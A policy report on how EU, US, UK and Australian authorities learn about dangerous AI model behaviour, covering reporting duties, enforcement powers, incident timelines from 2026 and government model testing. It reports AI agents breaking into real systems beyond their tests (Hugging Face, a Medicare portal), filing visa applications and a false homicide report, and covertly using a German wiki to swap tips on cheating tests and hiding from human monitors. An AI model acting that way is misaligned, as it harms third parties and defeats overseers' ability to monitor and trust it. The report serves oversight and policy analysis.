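All these deadlines depend on the company knowing what its model has done, so a shorter deadline would not help with an incident that nobody at the company has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

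The Act's coverage of unreleased models is also unclear. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from development. The Commission seems to read the Act broadly. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from test environments, and Virkkunen said the companies must always report such incidents. A company could cite the definition to contest this reading, and no court has ruled on the question.

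### The scientific panel's alert

The Act gives one group of outsiders a formal way to report a danger before anybody is hurt. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classed as a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

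"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel does not have to test the model itself, so a well-documented report from an outside researcher might be enough. Getting the panel to act on the report could be harder, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The panel's rules may allow voting by silence, where members normally count as agreeing unless they object. This could make a majority much easier to reach.

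Any panel member can start preparing an alert without being asked, but apparently without pay, because the regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask for information from the developer only with the support of a third of the panel, and must show that the task is impossible without that information. The AI Office can then refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate.

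Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It may close the alert without acting. It may also ask the panel for more information, and the alert then does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The regulation does not limit the number of these requests, so a hesitant official could delay the decision for a long time without missing the deadline.

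Two weeks is long enough to repeat a simple jailbreak and try it on rival models, a check that US officials apparently skipped in June. However, the AI Office has no duty to run that check before it closes or acts on an alert.

### Demanding documents and testing the model

The European Commission can use the power described on its *Article 91* page without waiting for an alert. It may demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power suits questions about a developer's conduct, such as which tests it ran before release. It also lets the Commission see dangerous test results that nobody had to report as incidents.

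Documents cannot show whether the developer's own tests were good enough, but the Commission can evaluate the model to find out. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. Thewording "in particular" means that the Commission can also open an evaluation after a newspaper story or an email from a member of the public. Before any evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

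The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026. They allow far more access than an ordinary customer has. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure the model runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is working. It may also ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, and the provider must ensure that no technical restriction materially hinders the evaluation.

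These provisions address several reasons why failing to find a dangerous capability in a test is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Testers who have the weights can train away the model's refusals and see what it can do without them. A minimum connection speed makes it harder for a provider to delay testing and makes a long series of attempts practical. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and then fix those particular weaknesses or learn what the government considers dangerous.

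The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, from the scientific panel or through an open call. They must be independent of AI providers, and in judging this the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This may rule out some of the best-qualified candidates, since outside evaluators have usually learned to test frontier models under contract to the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

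The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. Each access decision has its own time limit, and the Commission may extend it if the provider gives good reasons.

### From a finding to a recall

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission may then request. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its general duties, such as those on documentation. If an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask for mitigation measures. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

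The Commission has to evaluate a model before it can request mitigation, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, this means the Commission could have a model taken off the market based on an outside report alone, but would have to test it before requesting a milder measure, such as a better classifier. A court would probably not allow so much freedom, because any measure has to be "necessary and appropriate" and EU law generally requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works. A provider facing a recall without an evaluation would have a good argument that the Commission could not yet know whether a milder measure would work.

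In many cases the parties will settle before then. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic made similar promises to the US government in June, but a company that broke a binding commitment in the EU would risk having proceedings against it reopened.

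The European Commission can fine a company that ignores a request under Article 93. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act itself, false or missing information, and refusal to give access to a model. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must let the company respond, and its rules on proceedings allow at least 21 days for a written answer to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

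The same rules allow the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a "prima facie" finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that it appears so on first examination.

This is the closest EU equivalent to the Fable 5 order, but unlike that order, it cannot rest on danger alone. If a provider had tested its model properly, used reasonable safeguards and reported what it had to, a newly discovered jailbreak would not obviously amount to a breach. The Commission would have to argue that the jailbreak revealed a failure to mitigate systemic risk. A provider might also challenge the power itself. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, and the articles on which the Commission based its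 regulation authorise only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Act's obligations on providers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". It said it would continue these discussions after that date and use its formal powers where they were not sufficient.

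The AI Office used those powers within the month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, since Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities and 29 August was a Saturday.

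One set of requests concerned safety and security, including how companies used independent evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but the cash.ch headline *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

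Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. That goes further than the wording of Article 55, which requires adversarial testing but does not say who must carry it out. The commitment to use independent evaluators is in the Code, with exceptions. The Commission may therefore find it easier to hold signatories to that commitment than companies that did not sign.

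At a press briefing on 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give an overall picture. Three months into enforcement, the regulator with the strongest powers still could not count the incidents. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, but this does not prove that either company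 broke the law, because a newspaper can publish before a reporting deadline has passed and some events may not meet the definition of a serious incident.

Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that formal investigations were possible. The power to test models is in force, but the people and methods behind it are still new. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk. The scientific panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

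### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

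A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

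California's threshold for reporting is therefore higher than the EU's. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers during a test and nobody is injured. Under the EU Code, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California, the developer might have no duty to report the incident unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 clearly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. This gives the state some information about systems that the public cannot test. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the office has no power to examine the model. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so outside experts cannot check them either.

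Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue. SB 53 gives no official the power to order a test, require a new safeguard or withdraw a model. The Attorney General can subpoena documents under general powers. A public lawsuit may worry a developer more than the penalty.

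New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's SB 53 but cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Developers will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It would also have required developers to report a critical failure of their technical or administrative controls if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a serious jailbreak could have been reportable before it hurt anyone. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53.

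### The revoked federal rule and the British alternative

For about a year, the United States had a federal rule that covered findings as well as harm. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make them report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their adversarial tests to the Commerce Department.

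A developer that found a dangerous capability in its own tests would therefore have had to share the result even if nobody had been harmed. The order did not let the department block a release. Officials also depended on the developer to test well and report honestly. In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

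The United Kingdom has never had an AI-specific statute that obliges a developer to tell the government about a dangerous capability or an incident, and UK AISI cannot order a company to provide a model or change one. General laws still apply, so a company that loses personal data in an attack by an AI agent may have to notify the data-protection regulator. But that report comes from the victim, who may not know which model was responsible.

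The British approach has nonetheless produced a good deal of access. UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch, when the AI Office's legal powers had not yet taken effect. Developers cooperate because they value the testers' expertise and the government's goodwill. This cooperation depends on a good relationship, and it is least useful to the government when a developer has something to hide.

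### Protection for employees who report

Laws that rely on developers to report need a remedy for cases where a developer does not. An employee may be the only other person who knows what went unreported.

The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff. It forbids retaliation. If a person shows that they made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. The directive protects people who go to the press in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Insiders can also report anonymously to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act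 violation in the EU*, 2026).

But the directive protects reports of breaches of the law, and a dangerous capability is not necessarily a breach. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but that the company has complied with the Act has a weaker claim to protection.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager when they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The protection applies whether or not the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

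But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who sees an alarming test result, or a contractor who ran the test, would have to rely on general whistleblower statutes, which California, New York and the United Kingdom all have. These statutes may help someone who reports a danger to the public, but legislators did not design them for cases in which the harm may never occur and the evidence is a trade secret.

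### A researcher finds that a model helps with a weapon

Suppose a university chemist with no connection to the developer discovers that a released model gives serious help with making a chemical weapon. She has saved the prompts and answers, and two colleagues agree that the help goes beyond what textbooks offer. Nobody has used this help to hurt anyone.

She would probably tell the developer first. In the EU, her finding does not trigger an incident report because no harm has occurred. The developer must still assess and mitigate the risk. If it has signed the Code, it should also consider whether its report to the AI Office needs updating. If the developer decides that the help is not serious, the AI Office may never hear of her finding.

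The chemist could also tell the AI Office herself, but none of its new channels fits her case. According to Help Net Security, the public complaints tool does not cover complaints about the obligations of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the provider. A third channel is for companies that build their own products on the model and suspect its provider of a breach. She can still write an ordinary letter or approach a member of the scientific panel, but the rules do not entitle her to a reply.

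If an official takes the letter seriously, the Commission can demand the developer's chemistry evaluations and usage logs. It can then consult the Board, order access to the model, and appoint chemists to test it with and without its safeguards. If they confirm the finding, the Commission can request mitigation, a restriction, or, if nothing less would be enough, a recall. It can do all of this without the panel. The panel matters most when officials are unsure or uninterested, because an alert forces them to make a decision.

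The case is therefore most likely to stall at the beginning, because nobody qualified reads the letter. It could also stall in the panel, if a majority wants more evidence than the chemist can provide and the AI Office will not request it from the developer, or during the evaluation, for which the Act sets no final deadline. If the danger is urgent, the Commission could use the interim measures, but it would first have to identify an apparent breach.

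In California, she could deliver the report more easily, but it would be harder for anyone to act on it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as developers. Her finding does not qualify as a critical safety incident because the catastrophic risk has not materialised. The office could pass it to other state agencies or to the federal government, but it could not require the developer to respond to her.

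The Attorney General could investigate whether the developer had followed its published framework or made false statements about the risk. If the framework promised to reassess a model after credible outside evidence that it could help someone build weapons, ignoring that evidence would be a violation. Without such a promise, there might be no case, however dangerous the model was.

The developer could also argue that its case falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. The public source must be something other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), so Anthropic's main argument in June, that rival models could do the same thing, would not satisfy this exception. The developer would have to find the information in a book, a paper or a website.

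Nobody in California could compel a test to settle that argument. State officials would have to ask the developer to cooperate, or refer the finding to CAISI.

The outcome changes if somebody poisons three people with the model's help. In the EU, a company that has signed the Code would have 10 days to report a death after learning of its model's involvement, or 15 days if the victims survived with serious injuries. In California, the developer might still have no duty to report, because SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

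## How promptly have AI companies told governments about dangerous behaviour?

A reporting duty helps only if the developer notices what its model has done and tells somebody. In 2026 AI companies often took a long time to notice what their models had done, and at least once OpenAI was very slow to report it. The table lists the main incidents that came to light that year. In most of them, during a test or training run, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) did something its developer had not intended.

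| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority learned of it | When the public learned of it | Who spoke first in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | About two months, into June | Unknown; weeks before September, according to employees | Unknown; the European Commission had a report by 7 September | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
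| OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | The Australian prime minister |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim; unknown whether OpenAI also reported it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta's disclosure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Meta |
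| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | October | October | Unclear |

Someone other than the developer was the first to report the incident in four of the seven cases. This share doesn't reliably measure how often developers come forward, because it excludes incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, far more than the public has heard about in any detail.

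### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the Australian state of Victoria spent per head on medicines for skin disease, according to Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata”* (2026). When the agent could not find the figure, it took unauthorised steps and obtained non-public files from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The damage seems to have been small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held aggregate statistics and no medical histories or bank details, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

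The dates are unusually clear because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, US time. By 12 August, 55 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after going back through records of earlier runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

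Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That might explain a delay of a few days, but not a month. Services Australia could have started checking its own server with very little information, and the email OpenAI eventually sent was only five paragraphs long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It is not clear whether Altman knew about it by then.

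OpenAI sent the email to a public address for security tips, which received a lot of spam and was checked by the agency once a day. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made the breach public by 24 September, when Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) appeared. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government was not well prepared to receive an outside report either.

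The first notice may also have been incomplete. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but Qubit's summary of the apology OpenAI published on 29 September lists access data among the things the agent obtained. OpenAI may have learned more between the email and the apology. That would be a reason to send an early notice and correct it later, and Kwon told the hearing that the company had come to the same view.

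### Hugging Face and the German wiki

Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, detected the July break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent had carried out the break-in, that the company did not know which model the agent ran on, and that it had told law enforcement.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, as described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, about a day later. The failure was in detection, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have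 led to an earlier response.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack but also said that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert of 19 July came three days after the victim had made the attack public. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the US authorities. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on this and that neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had replied by 23 July.

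On 28 July OpenAI added that its review so far had found no other activity of similar severity or scale. It had apparently not yet found the Medicare breach, which was then almost six weeks old. The statement may still be accurate, since that breach was much smaller. The reliability of such an assurance depends on how much of its records the developer has searched.

The German wiki case is worse for OpenAI because its employees seem to have known about it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site, as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents that swapped tips for cheating on tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, so the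 researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably found the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that it had already disclosed similar misbehaviour and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. This defence has some merit. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the agents' activity on the wiki is not clearly either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose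 AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The wiki incident, in which agents secretly coordinated to cheat on tests, would plausibly qualify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in much the same way.

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, though answering did not require an industry standard. The European Commission did receive an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. If it arrived before the Reuters story, that suggests a legal duty was more effective than the letter from Congress. But OpenAI may have sent the report only after the story was published.

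### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face case may have led other developers to check their records or to see silence as riskier. Whether Anthropic and Meta were prompt depends on when each first knew what had happened.

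Google confirmed in September, after press reports, that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, at least three months earlier. The account in bzh.life calls this the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and getting into real systems, although Anthropic's breaches began in April. When companies disclose incidents late and out of order, it is hard to tell even which happened first.

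Anthropic was quicker to report a later set of incidents once it had found them. One of its models filed a visa application through the State Department's public web form in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department in October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, which relays reporting by Axios. Detection was again the longer delay, as the first application had gone unnoticed for about four months. The department had not processed any of the applications, and the model had not breached its systems. In a separate case, Claude sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a homicide. Anthropic published its own report, which confirmed the Philadelphia incident, the evening after it contacted the department.

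The White House responded through its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy. The group said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate late reports. It did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement.

### Telling governments before release

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a danger in advance when it told governments about the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to the public.

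UK AISI tested the model, and the US administration reviewed the list of organisations that would get access. The June executive order came about two months after Anthropic informed officials, but the timing does not prove Anthropic's warning caused the order.

Early notice gave governments time to measure the model and to influence who could use it. It was too late to do either about the break-in, which was already three months old. Early notice also reduced Anthropic's freedom somewhat, as the later quarrel over its additions to the list showed.

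The case is weak evidence that developers will report bad news early. The ability to find software flaws is dangerous, but customers also want to pay for it, so a warning about it is also an advertisement. Combs reports that Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, similarly called OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face "a masterclass in branding and marketing". The statement described an "unprecedented" incident involving state-of-the-art abilities. The Medicare breach had no such appeal, and Kwon himself described it as "not super-sophisticated".

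### What a company stands to lose

The Fable 5 order showed developers how quickly a reported weakness can lead to a shutdown. They also have to consider liability. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A victim not on friendly terms with the developer might sue. Customers might also move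 to a competitor that has disclosed nothing.

A company that stays silent avoids the costs of disclosure unless somebody finds out. If disclosure would cost the company D, and exposure after a period of silence would cost it S, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below D/S. For example, if a company expects exposure to cost five times as much as disclosure, it would expect to save money by staying silent if it put the chance of exposure below 20%.

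In the Medicare case, the portal held no patient records, and much of the anger in Australia was about the delay. OpenAI had to send an executive to apologise in Sydney, and it promised to give the affected agencies expertise and to let Australian institutions use its most advanced models free for cyber defence. Being found out would probably have hurt OpenAI even more. But Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting it, even though it took a month, but a government should not count on every company doing the same.

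### When silence reveals bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that companies have reason to disclose information even without a legal duty. Suppose every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, the scores are spread evenly, and a company can withhold its score but cannot falsify it. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each company scores 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent companies score between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so the companies above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. By this argument, regulators can infer from a company's silence that its score is very low.

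The argument works only if outsiders know that every company has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it breaks down when some companies may have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Suppose 75 of 100 companies have searched their records for incidents and 25 have not, and outsiders cannot tell which is which. Companies that have searched will then publish only if they score above about 33. The 25 with lower scores stay silent, as do the 25 that never searched. The first group averages about 17 and the second 50, so outsiders assume a silent company scores about 33, which benefits a company whose true score is 10.

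Half of the silent companies in this example are hiding bad results, and an outsider cannot tell which ones. If q is the share of companies that have not looked, the cut-off is 100√q/(1 + √q), which falls to about 9 when only one company in a hundred has not looked. Regulators can therefore make silence more informative by ensuring that companies look, even before they punish anyone for hiding results.

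In 2026, real companies were much closer to Dye's example than to the original argument. OpenAI is now reviewing agent activity back to November 2025. It told reporters and politicians that the review covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, or it may not have paid for a search like that. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. That statement is stronger evidence if Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI says it is searching, which the committee could not easily check.

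A duty to report can even make companies less willing to look for problems. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 2012) points out that a company has more reason to investigate its product if it can keep a bad result to itself. A deadline that runs from the day of discovery therefore gives companies a reason not to investigate. It would have applied to the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but didn't report it, but not to the 55 days before OpenAI discovered it. To make discovery faster, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

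### What the investigations had found by late 2026

The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The next day, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, and the agency also planned to question senior executives under oath.

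The subpoenas could produce the internal dates missing from the table. But the FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive practices towards consumers, so telling a government late is not obviously a violation. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* links the subpoenas to a suit that eight state attorneys general had filed against OpenAI the day before. That suit apparently concerns ChatGPT's effects on young people, so it is unlikely to establish when OpenAI knew about its agents' behaviour.

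Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Ryan promised House hearings if the Democrats won a majority in November. Members of Congress could draw on a review of the attack by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but OpenAI had limited that review to about a week of activity.

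Australia got more information, and got it faster. Less than two weeks after Albanese's announcement, a joint parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in public. He confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public, and said OpenAI had found no further cases in Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. A government task force is investigating separately, and officials were considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

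The documents tabled in November were released because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

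## What have governments learned by testing models themselves?

A government that tests models itself can find problems before a company notices and reports them. But in Britain and the United States, government testing depends on voluntary agreements, so the government usually needs the company to provide the model. It can test only open-weight models without the developer's help, because anybody can download and run them.

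### How a model reaches the testers

In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give major new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. UK AISI's arrangements include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best ones available, so it did not test most models.

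UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers regard the institute as a trusted testing partner, so they let it switch off the classifiers that block hacking when it measures a model's capability. The classifiers stay on when testers try to get past the safeguards, as in the tests of Fable 5 before its launch.

Testing time before release matters because long test runs reveal abilities that short ones miss. The US executive order of June 2026 offers agencies up to 30 days with a model. That is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be participating.

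Government testers can also use classified knowledge. For example, they may know which steps real attackers have failed at, and can check whether a model helps with those steps. But they may be unable to explain the result to the developer. The developer could learn that its model had crossed a risk threshold without learning which answers had worried the testers, which would make the problem harder to fix.

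UK AISI publishes summaries of many of its results. CAISI used to publish reports on particular models too, but had stopped by August 2026.

### The 32-step attack

AISI measures hacking ability in two main ways. It has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, which test separate skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in web software, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network.

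In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 soon became the second, succeeding in 2 of 10. In May, a newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can do something, but they are too few to rank models precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as that between 3 and 6 successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

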